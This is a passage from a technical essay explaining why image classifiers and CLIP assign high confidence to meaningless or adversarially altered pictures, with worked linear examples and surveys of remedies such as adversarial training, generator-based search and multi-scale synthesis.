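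A generative model learns the joint probability $p(x, y)$, which also gives $p(x)$, the probability of the picture. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that such a model might be harder to fool, because a low $p(x)$ would expose a strange picture. They could not test this in 2014 because generative models did not yet work well on pictures as large as ImageNet's.

Other evidence suggests that a generative model is not enough. Goodfellow and colleagues found that small optimized changes to MNIST digits raised one such model's error rate from 0.88% to 97.5%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites later reports of generative models that give high probability to kinds of pictures absent from their training data, which means that estimates of $p(x)$ have errors too.

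The hypothesis explains why training allows fooling images to exist, but not why the classifier should assign them to one class with high confidence rather than spread its confidence evenly over the classes.

### Small effects in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the high confidence by simple addition. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel changes by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that its weight favours, the score rises by

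$$\sum_i w_i \, \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w_i) = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \, m \, n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of pixels. With enough pixels the total is large even if $\epsilon$ is too small to see. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their typical total grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. This is why a classifier can withstand heavy random noise and fail on a faint optimized pattern.

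The effect is easy to produce. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it had an error rate of 1.6%. They then changed every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, making it lighter or darker depending on the sign of its weight. This raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read the digits.

Neural networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. If this near-linearity causes meaningless images to score high, those images should lie along broad directions rather than in rare pockets, so an optimizer should find them easily. Simple linear models should be fooled too, and models that do not extrapolate along straight lines should be harder to fool.

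Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving several MNIST classifiers 10,000 pictures of pure noise and counting any confidence above 50% as an error. A neural network made errors on 98.35% of the pictures, with an average confidence of 92.8%, and a linear classifier made errors on 59.8%. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores a picture by its closeness to stored points, made none. The test was easier to fail because the noise had a standard deviation of 1, which put about two thirds of its values outside the 0 to 1 range of pixels in real digits.

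The researchers concluded that evolution is "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the stripes and symmetry of evolved pictures come from the encoding and are not needed to fool a network. But one cannot choose the class with noise alone. Of the neural network's false positives, 45.3% were classified as "5" and none as "8". On CIFAR-10, adding a single gradient step to the noise produced the intended class 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

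### A worked example

A made-up linear classifier shows how a search arrives at a high score. Its pictures have 10,000 pixels with values between −1 and 1. The first 100 pixels are meaningful and have a weight of 0.05 each. The other 9,900 have a weight of 0.01 each:

$$s(x) = 0.05 \sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i + 0.01 \sum_{i=101}^{10{,}000} x_i$$

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. In real images of the first class all the meaningful pixels are +1, and in real images of the second they are all −1. They contribute $100 \times 0.05 = 5$ or −5. The other pixels are random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their total contribution has a standard deviation of

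$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{9{,}900} \approx 0.1$$

Real images therefore score about ±5, give or take 0.1. Zero is 50 standard deviations away, and the classifier is almost never wrong.

The highest possible score comes from setting every pixel to +1:

$$100 \times 0.05 + 9{,}900 \times 0.01 = 5 + 99 = 104$$

Pixels that have nothing to do with the class contribute 99 of this total. Each has only a fifth of the weight of a meaningful pixel, but there are 99 times as many. In a real image these pixels stay close to zero and their contributions cancel out, so the test set can't be used to measure how much they could add.

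Now consider three searches that start from random images, in which each pixel is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

**Random search.** The average score of a random image is 0, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.05^2 + 9{,}900 \times 0.01^2} = \sqrt{0.25 + 0.99} \approx 1.11$$

The best of a million draws from a normal distribution lies on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of a million random images scores about $4.86 \times 1.11 \approx 5.4$, more than a typical real image does. The meaningful pixels account for 0.25 of the variance of 1.24, or about 20%, so on average they contribute only 1.1 of the 5.4. At that level, about 61 of the 100 meaningful pixels are +1 and 39 are −1, so they barely form a pattern.

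**Single-pixel search.** This is a minimal form of evolution: flip one random pixel, and keep the flip if the score rises. Because all the weights are positive, the search keeps every flip from −1 to +1 and rejects every flip the other way. Any pixel that it has tried at least once is therefore +1. The probability that 10,000 trials miss a given pixel is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.368$$

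The missed pixels are still random and average 0, so the expected score is $104 \times (1 - 0.368) \approx 66$. The search passes 5, the score of a real image, after about 500 trials, when the meaningful pixels contribute about 0.24 of those 5 points.

Gradient search follows the input gradient, which for a linear score is the list of weights. All the weights here are positive, so a gradient-sign step raises every pixel by the same amount. A single step of 2, with pixel values capped at +1, turns every −1 into +1 and brings the score to 104.

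| Picture | Tries | Score | From meaningful pixels | From the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical real image | – | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Best random image | 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Single-pixel search | 10,000 | 66 | 3 | 63 |
| Gradient-sign step | 1 | 104 | 5 | 99 |

A gradient step proportional to the weights would move the meaningful pixels five times as far as the others. But when the meaningful pixels had all reached +1, the others would average 0.2 and together add 19.8 to the score, four times as much as the meaningful pixels.

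None of the three procedures uses information about the classifier's errors. Random search and single-pixel search compare scores, and the gradient step uses the weights. A search can use only the score, which does not include the distinction between meaningful and meaningless pixels made in the description of the example.

Small adversarial changes work by the same arithmetic. If a real image of the second class has a score of −5, adding 0.1 to each of the 9,900 other pixels (one standard deviation of their ordinary noise) raises the score by 9.9, to 4.9. The classifier then assigns the image to the wrong class with high confidence.

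### What the linear model leaves out

In the example, the gradient is the same everywhere, so every search that keeps raising the score heads for the same picture, and the searches differ only in speed. In a real network, the gradient varies from image to image, and different searches end at different pictures, such as static or stripes. With 1,000 classes, a search must also raise one logit more than any other.

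Pixels also interact in a real network. Gupta and colleagues ran a search like the single-pixel one above on ResNet-50, and it typically fooled the network by changing only 1.25% of a black picture. In the linear example, setting a random 1.25% of the pixels to +1 in an all-zero image would add only about 1.3 to the score. This suggests that a few pixels can matter much more in a real network once others have been changed.

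The example also simplifies what makes an image meaningful. At the maximum, all 100 meaningful pixels are +1, so someone who looked only at those would agree with the classifier. But people look at the whole picture, and its meaning depends on how its parts are arranged. The example shows where a high score comes from, but we can't use it to predict what people will recognize.

Some evidence suggests that linearity does not fully explain how neural networks behave. A network made of simple switching units divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treats the network as roughly linear around a picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the path from a photograph to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, more than a path in a random direction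 does. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks with many small steps work better than attacks with a single large step, which should not happen if the network is linear.

These findings refute the strict version of the claim. But a function can still rise fairly steadily across many regions if its slopes in them are similar, and that is enough for many small effects to add up.

### Confidence far from the training data

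Hein and colleagues proved that, for a common type of network, confidence must become extreme far enough from the data. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. If we multiply all the values of a picture $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, the picture eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, every logit changes linearly with $\alpha$.

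Unless two logits have exactly the same slope, the steepest one pulls away from the rest. Suppose the two largest slopes are 0.3 and 0.1. At $\alpha = 50$ the gap has grown by 10, and at $\alpha = 100$ by 20. With a gap of 10 between two classes the confidence is already 99.995%. The theorem states that for almost every $x$ some class $k$ satisfies

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} P_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

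Adjusting the softmax afterwards cannot prevent this, because dividing all the logits by a constant only delays the limit.

The theorem does not hold for every kind of classifier. Hein and colleagues also prove that an RBF network's confidences approach an even split between the classes as the input moves away from its stored points. This result agrees with the 2014 noise experiment. But RBF networks handle ordinary variation poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that linear units respond to everything in a certain direction, which helps them recognize new examples of a class but also makes them respond too strongly to unfamiliar inputs.

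Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit and so $\alpha$ cannot grow forever. Even within that limit, an image can be far from any real one. In the linear example, a real image lies about $0.1 \times \sqrt{9{,}900} \approx 10$ units from the centre of its class, while the picture that scores 104 lies about 100 units away. The theorem also covers only distant inputs, so the effect of small changes to a photograph needs a different explanation, such as many small effects adding up.

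### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the high scores that have so far looked like mistakes rest on real information. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates with it after the worst small change to the picture. Training for accuracy rewards every useful feature, whether or not it is robust or visible to people.

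A change to the linear example illustrates the idea. Suppose that each of the 9,900 other pixels averages +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other. This shift is a tenth of the pixel's own noise, and nobody would notice it. Added up with the weights, it comes to

$$9{,}900 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.99$$

This is ten times the noise of 0.1 in the total, so these pixels alone would be enough to classify real images almost perfectly, and it would make sense to learn the small weights. But changing each pixel by 0.02 reverses the evidence, and the highest possible score is still 104. At that maximum, each of these pixels is at 100 times its average value in real images of the class. A search guided only by the score proceeds the same way whether the weights reflect real evidence or are left over from training.

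To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 photographs slightly so that a network put them in a wrong class, and then gave them that wrong label. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. When they had picked the wrong classes at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for chance and 95.3% for training on the original data.

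One objection is that random relabelling leaves a little ordinary, visible information in the data. A second version therefore gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label, so anything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned something about cats from the invisible changes.

If different networks learn the same invisible features, an image that exploits them should fool more than one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures, and adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those pictures. The partial transfer of evolved images between networks is also consistent with shared features. The images that did not transfer need another explanation, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that there are others.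 They mention that another researcher constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn anything useful.

It is still an open question whether "feature" is the right word for these patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the term, but grants that the idea explains well why adversarial examples exist and transfer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such patterns exist in the world or are artifacts, and suggests that people may miss them because human vision is too coarse or cannot combine details spread across an image.

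The feature account competes most directly with those that locate the cause in the network. It implies that an ordinary training method will produce fragile classifiers whenever the data contain fragile patterns. But networks with random weights, which have learned no patterns from data, also have adversarial examples (*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, 2025). Learned features are therefore not necessary for the effect, though they may well cause much of it in trained networks.

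### Interference inside the network

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with $n$ neurons can represent more than $n$ features if only a few are active at a time. This is called superposition. The features then correspond to directions that are not quite at right angles, so activating one slightly activates others.

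If a target feature overlaps with feature $i$ by $\epsilon_i$, and a search activates each of these features by $\delta_i$, the target's activation changes by

$$\sum_i \delta_i \, \epsilon_i$$

Fifty features that each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and are each activated by 0.2, together add 1 to the target's activation. On ordinary pictures the interference is small, and the network learns a threshold that suppresses it. In an optimized picture, the contributions can line up so that their total exceeds the threshold, and this can happen at every layer. Small effects add up as in 2014, but across features instead of pixels. This would also explain why the resulting pictures look like noise, since the features that interfere with a target can be unrelated to it.

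Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced both, and networks without it had about twice as much interference between features. However, vulnerability dropped at one arrangement of the features, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their superposition would suggest.

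The evidence from ResNet18, a real image network, is indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate superposed features, reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but they have no way to change superposition in a real network to test its effect. A second study, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), also connects vulnerability to this interference.

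Superposition offers a different explanation of the relabelling experiment. On this account, a new network can learn from the invisible changes because they contain interfering combinations of useful features. The changes carry real information, but they need not match any pattern found in photographs of cats.

### How far the confident regions extend

Other explanations rely on the number of dimensions alone. In some high-dimensional spaces, even a small set of errors lies close to most points. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this effect probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real pictures may have much more structure than the theorems assume. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested key assumptions of such theories on data and found violations.

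Salvatore and colleagues instead measured the regions that a network assigns to its classes. Their method, which is close to unconstrained feature visualization, starts from random noise and stops once the confidence passes 90%. They repeated this many times for each CIFAR-10 class and examined how the resulting images vary.

One of their measures is the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

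where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the pictures along direction $j$. If they vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 50. Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have a ratio of about 10. The pictures that a standard network confidently put in that class had a ratio of about 3,060, out of 3,072 possible dimensions. For a network trained on ImageNet the figures were about 20 for photographs and more than 130,000, out of 150,528, for the optimized pictures.

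CLIP gave similar results. Salvatore and colleagues required a score of 0.6, twice what a real picture usually gets for a matching caption. All the pictures looked like noise. The participation ratio was above 135,000, and it was just as high for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

These measurements support the 2014 suggestion that a class's region is far larger than the part its photographs occupy. They also explain why a search rarely needs to go far. Salvatore and colleagues calculated the average squared distance from a random picture to a simple rounded shape in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The squared distance was about 500 for a shape with few dimensions, which is about the same as between two random pictures, but about 50 for a shape that extended in every direction. Across 18 networks, those with higher-dimensional regions were also easier to attack.

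A search that starts from random noise and stops soon afterwards will produce a high participation ratio, because the noise itself varies almost equally in every direction. The ratio shows that confident pictures exist near starting points all over the space, but not that most of the pictures in between are confident too. The regions of the ten classes can't each fill nearly the whole space, because the classifier can't assign more than 90% confidence to two classes for the same picture.

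Salvatore and colleagues dispute the feature account. They argue that adversarially trained networks do more than ignore certain features, since their entire high-scoring regions have fewer dimensions. But the two accounts answer somewhat different questions, because theirs describes how much of the input space gets a high score, while the feature account explains why training produced weights that assign those scores.

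### The optimizer's curse

Selecting for a high score tends to favor overestimates, whatever causes the errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in business decisions. A company estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen project will tend to turn out worse than estimated, because a project is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high.

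The proof takes one line. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate $a$ and the option with the highest true value $b$. Then

$$V_a - \mu_a \;\ge\; V_a - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The first step holds because $\mu_b$ is at least $\mu_a$, and the second because $V_a$ is at least $V_b$. The last expression averages zero because nobody chose $b$ for its estimate. So the expected disappointment $V_a - \mu_a$ is at least zero.

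*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal value whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. It is smaller if the estimates share errors, because an error that raises every estimate equally does not affect the choice.

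The expected disappointment is also smaller if the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the best one is chosen 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22, but in a 2007 correction they attributed the difference to an error in their simulation. The disappointment therefore shrinks more slowly than they first reported as the true values move further apart.

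The linear example fits this description if we treat the contribution of the meaningful pixels as the true value and the full score as the estimate. The other pixels add zero on average over random images, so the estimate is unbiased. But the best of a million images scores 5.4 and has a true value of about 1.1, a disappointment of 4.3.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. For random images this means multiplying the score by 0.2, the meaningful pixels' share of the variance, which correctly lowers 5.4 to 1.1. But this multiplies every score by the same number, so the same image still scores highest. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) similarly argues that the choice need not be bad, even though its estimate is too optimistic.

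The correction also fails for stronger searches. It reduces the gradient step's score of 104 to 21, although the meaningful pixels can contribute at most 5. Smith and Winkler model a choice from a list of options that exists before anyone looks at the estimates. A gradient search uses the estimate to construct its option, so it can reach errors that would almost never occur by chance. Only one of the $2^{10{,}000}$ possible images with pixels of ±1 scores 104.

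The harm that selection does depends on the set of candidates. In the linear example, the highest-scoring of a million *real* images scores about 5.5, almost the same as the best of a million random images. But 5 of that 5.5 comes from meaningful pixels, because real images differ by 10 in true value and only by about 0.1 in error.

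## Changes that make the results meaningful

In the linear example, the picture the search ends on depends on the classifier's weights, which pictures the search can reach, and how strongly it optimizes. Researchers have tried changing all three by training classifiers differently, steering searches towards more natural pictures, and searching less. These remedies change what the program computes while leaving the purpose of running it the same.

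### Retraining on fooling images

The most direct remedy is to train the classifier on images that fool it. Nguyen and colleagues added a class called "fooling images" to the training data, filled it with CPPN pictures evolved to fool a first network, and trained a second network on the enlarged set. They could then evolve pictures to fool the second network, add those to the class and train a third. The added class is something like the "rubbish class" that standard classifiers lack.

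The MNIST experiment continued until there were fifteen networks. The extra class started with 6,000 pictures and grew by 1,000 each time, until it made up about a quarter of the training set. The networks still classified real digits well, with error rates between 0.83% and 1.01%, but evolution kept producing new pictures that fooled them. The median confidence fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but both times it was back above 97% for the next network. For the fifteenth, it was 99.15%.

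Retraining seemed to work better on ImageNet. After one round, the median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The extra class had to contain 9,000 pictures, about seven times as many as an ordinary class. Without that imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling.

The drop is less impressive than it looks, because the second network had partly learned to detect the CPPN encoding. When Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the extra class. The training pictures in that class probably encouraged this, because they included some from the first generation of each run, before selection had raised their scores much. The researchers suspect that CPPN pictures are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits, which would explain why only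 the ImageNet network improved. The new search used CPPNs again, so the experiment doesn't show how the second network would classify static or images made by gradient ascent.

Another simple idea is to require high confidence from several networks at once. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidences of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a slight variant of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found pictures with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. When three confidences average 90%, the lowest must be at least 70%. Few pictures evolved on one architecture happen to fool another, but a search that uses all the scores selects for the ones that do.

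### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds the search for errors into the training itself. Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the average loss $L$ on labelled photographs small. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst nearby version of each photograph:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \right]$$

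The inner part attacks each photograph $x$ with label $y$, taking a few gradient steps to find a change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss as much as possible. The outer part then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered photograph correctly, and the next attack runs against the new weights. Unlike the 2014 retraining, this produces new errors close to real photographs at every step.

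The linear example shows what this does to a classifier. A real image of the first class scores about 5. An attack that may change every pixel by 0.1 can lower the score by

$$0.1 \times (100 \times 0.05 + 9{,}900 \times 0.01) = 0.1 \times 104 = 10.4$$

which takes it to −5.4, in the wrong class. The 9,900 other pixels account for 9.9 of the 10.4. If training sets their weights to zero, the image still scores 5 and the attack can take away only 0.5. The input gradient is then zero everywhere except at the 100 meaningful pixels, and the highest possible score falls from 104 to 5. A search can reach it only by completing the meaningful pattern.

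Adversarial training discards real evidence if an attack can easily reverse it. In the version of the example where each of the other pixels is very slightly brighter in one class, training makes the network ignore those faint differences. The meaningful pixels are enough without them, but a network that needed them would become less accurate.

### Why the gradients start to look like objects

The input gradient of an ordinary ImageNet network looks like noise to a person, but that of an adversarially trained network often shows the object's outlines and textures. Researchers call this resemblance to the object perceptual alignment. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation based on the directions in which a picture can change. Natural pictures form the data manifold. Some directions lead along it to other natural pictures,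 but most lead off it, towards static.

Suppose we add a little random noise $u$ to a picture and call the part of it that leads off the manifold $u_\text{off}$. One can measure how much of the classifier's reaction comes from that part:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[ f(x + u_\text{off}) - f(x) \right]^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[ f(x + u) - f(x) \right]^2}$$

For very small noise, $f(x+u) - f(x)$ is approximately $\nabla f \cdot u$, so $\rho$ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. A classifier therefore ignores off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient points towards other natural pictures. In the linear example, if we count only the meaningful pixels as the manifold, $\rho$ is 0.99/1.24, or about 80%, before adversarial training and zero afterwards.

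Srinivas and colleagues also prove that an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true probability of every label, has a gradient confined to the part of the image relevant to the label. When the task is to tell cats from dogs in many different settings, that part is the animal, not the background.

Adversarial training has no information about which directions are natural, and it penalizes sensitivity in all of them equally. But the network must also classify the training photographs correctly, so it has to stay sensitive to the differences between classes. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that the network therefore stays sensitive only in the directions it needs to tell the classes apart, and they support this with experiments. They compared classifiers' gradients with those of generative models and found that the resemblance grew with off-manifold robustness. The resemblance also appeared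 in networks trained with random noise or with a penalty on the size of the gradient, so attacks during training are not the only way to get meaningful gradients.

Too much robustness can be harmful. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three levels of robustness: weak, excessive, and a middle range in which a classifier behaves much like the ideal one. Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2023), whose method *MAGIC* edits photographs with a classifier's gradient, report that strongly robust networks neglect fine edges and details. With a very small $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, their network kept the accuracy of a standard classifier and still gave structured gradients. Good gradients evidently need less robustness than security does, since such a network would offer little protection against a determined attacker.

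### Pictures from a single classifier

If the gradient points towards real objects, following it should produce them. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, tried this with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and no generator, smoothness penalty or other regularizer. For each picture, they drew a random starting point $x_0$ from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the photographs of the class. This gives a blurry patch with roughly the right colours. They then raised the score for the class while staying within a fixed distance of the start:

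$$x = \arg\min_{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y)$$

The results are recognizable animals and objects. The same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs, turned horses into zebras and converted rough sketches into detailed pictures.

The program used here, projected gradient descent, is a standard attack on classifiers. Against an ordinary network it finds changes that people cannot see or make sense of, but with this network it added stripes to an image of a horse.

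On ImageNet, the pictures had an Inception score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN and 332 for real photographs. But their FID was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their samples are "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to carry over to other networks, so the Inception network also classifies them with high confidence. The Inception score is therefore a poor measure of the quality of pictures made by maximizing a classifier's score.

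The classifier was only 45% accurate, compared with 57% for the much older AlexNet. The quality of its gradients also depends on what it has learned. One adversarially trained network, for example, produced poor translations between horses and zebras, apparently because it relied more on backgrounds than on the animals. Adversarial training also protects only against the kind of change used in training. People and adversarially trained networks still responded differently to the images that Reznik and colleagues evolved through BigGAN.

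### Guidance with an adversarially trained classifier

An adversarially trained classifier can also steer a diffusion model, but existing ones are unsuitable because the pictures they would have to score are noisy. Kawar and colleagues trained a new one by adding the diffusion process's noise to each training picture, then attacking the noisy picture until the classifier made an error or the attack ran out of steps. They compared it with Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, which was trained on noisy pictures without attacks. The table gives their results for 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet pictures. Precision, the counterpart of recall, is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones.

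| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Noise-trained and adversarially trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The diffusion model in all three rows received the class label as an input, so even the unguided pictures were conditioned on the right class. Guidance from an ordinary noise-trained classifier lowered the FID by 2.94, and adversarial training lowered it by another 0.12. About 96% of the total improvement therefore came with the ordinary classifier.

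FID depends on a classifier too, so Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare the pictures. They generated 200 pairs, one picture with each classifier, using the same class and random numbers within a pair, and asked which picture was more realistic and fitted the label better. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the picture made with the adversarially trained classifier, 32.4% favoured the one made with the ordinary classifier, and the rest expressed no preference. Of the answers that expressed a preference, about 55% favoured the adversarially trained classifier. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and in some pairs the ordinary classifier gave better lighting or focus.

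Kawar and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for their method. They argue that ordinary training leaves a classifier's gradients free to vary, whereas in adversarial training the attack follows the gradients, so any change to them affects the loss. This argument fails for their own example, adding the same function to every logit, because that leaves the loss and therefore the attack unchanged. Adversarial training does limit how much the loss can rise anywhere within the attack's reach. This discourages steep slopes that continue over that distance, but hardly affects tiny, rapid wiggles like the sine error. The evidence that adversarial training improves gradients is mainly experimental.

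Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) also found a benefit in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*. They worked with flow matching, a relative of diffusion that turns noise into a picture along a smooth path. They trained a classifier to distinguish points on the model's own paths from points on paths traced backwards from real photographs, and used its gradient to nudge new pictures towards the second kind. On CIFAR-10 this improved the FID from 4.34 to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and extra corrections helped only erratically. A network trained directly to predict the direction of more probable pictures did slightly better, with an FID of 3.37.

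That comparison bears on the suggestion from 2014 that a model of $p(x)$ would be harder to fool. One can train a single network to do both jobs, since

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

and the first term is an ordinary classifier. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes how repeated small steps through such a joint model tend to move any input towards pictures that are more probable under the model. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) uses the same family of models to explain why adversarial training lets classifiers generate pictures. But *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) notes that classifiers reinterpreted this way still make worse pictures than dedicated generative models.

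### Searching through an image generator

Instead of changing the classifier, one can keep the search away from static. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, returned to feature visualization with a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$, called a code, into a picture. They searched over the code:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \left( f_c(G(z)) - \lambda \|z\| \right)$$

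The gradient passes back through the classifier to the image, and then through the generator to its input code. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the generator to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet, so most images it can produce look somewhat like photographs.

The search still needed limits on the code given to the generator. Each number in the code stands for the activation of one unit, and Nguyen and colleagues kept it between zero and three standard deviations of what real photographs produce. This improved the pictures substantially, because a code far outside the normal range is unlike those the generator was trained on, just as static is unlike the images a classifier was trained on.

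The results were the most realistic visualizations yet, with whole table lamps and birds where earlier methods had produced fragments. But the generator might have supplied that structure by itself. To test this, the researchers trained three new networks, each on 1,000 normal classes and 1,000 classes of altered copies of the same photographs. For one network they cut the copies into quarters and reassembled them in random order, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the pictures. With the same generator, the visualizations for normal classes looked normal, while those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out details. So the classifier determines much of the picture, including its overall layout.

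This also weakens the conclusion that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune drew in 2014, when they inferred from the repeated stitches and buttons that networks mostly learn local features. The later pictures indicate that a network can hold a lot of information about whole objects even when a search over pixels or CPPNs does not reveal it. Where the visualizations showed only patches of texture, the training photographs often did too. For example, only 2% of the "school bus" photographs showed the bus in a standard full view. When the researchers moved such photographs into their own class and retrained the network, the visualization for that class showed an entire bus.

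The method worked best on CaffeNet, the network used to train the generator, and less well on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. It also had trouble with faces. The researchers found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognizable it was, so they could not use activation to identify the good pictures, even among those the generator could produce.

A generator also keeps pictures natural without ensuring that they show the right thing, as *FuseDream*'s dog demonstrated.

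### All resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get recognizable pictures out of CLIP without a generator or adversarial training. They write the picture as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and adjust all the layers together:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \tanh \left( \sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r) \right)$$

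Here $P_r$ is the layer with $r$ by $r$ pixels, and the tanh function keeps brightness between 0 and 1. The search raises the CLIP score for a caption.

Suppose enlarging a layer just repeats each value. A cell in the 8-by-8 layer then covers 28 by 28, or 784, pixels of the final picture, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. If all 784 pixels have the same gradient, the cell's gradient is 784 times as large. If the pixel gradients alternate in a fine checkerboard, they cancel and the cell's gradient is zero. Broad shapes therefore grow much faster than fine patterns, as they do with the weighted waves used in feature visualization. The method changes which pictures the search reaches first, but the finest layer can still represent any picture, including static.

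The other components are random shifts of up to 56 pixels, added noise, and an average over three CLIP models. Fort and Whitaker use a single caption to show what each component contributes. Plain pixel optimization gives the usual noise. With shifts, added noise and three models, some structure appears but the picture remains incoherent. Adding the layers produces a natural-looking scene after only 100 steps. The amount of detail also falls off across scales as it does in photographs, although nothing in the objective requires it.

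They conclude that the pictures CLIP scores highly include both noise and natural scenes, and that which kind the search finds depends on the route it takes. Their evidence is largely example pictures. They also concede that quality varies between runs, that some CLIP models work badly for no obvious reason, and that nobody has a complete theory of why the layers suppress noise so well. The search can also get a high CLIP score by writing the words of the caption into the picture. To discourage this, they subtract part of the score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". The layers don't prevent it, because large letters are also a coarse pattern.

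*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the method, with a coarsest layer of 8 by 8 pixels, to avoid patterns that depend on one model's quirks and transfer poorly to others.

### Searching less

In the linear example, a search that starts from a blank image can't avoid errors by stopping early, even if errors grow as the score rises. Suppose all pixels begin at zero and the search moves them in proportion to their weights. When the score reaches 5, the score of a real image, the meaningful pixels contribute only 1.0 and the others 4.0. These proportions are the same at every step, so no stopping point is better than another. Salvatore and colleagues' searches on CLIP stopped at a set score and still ended in noise.

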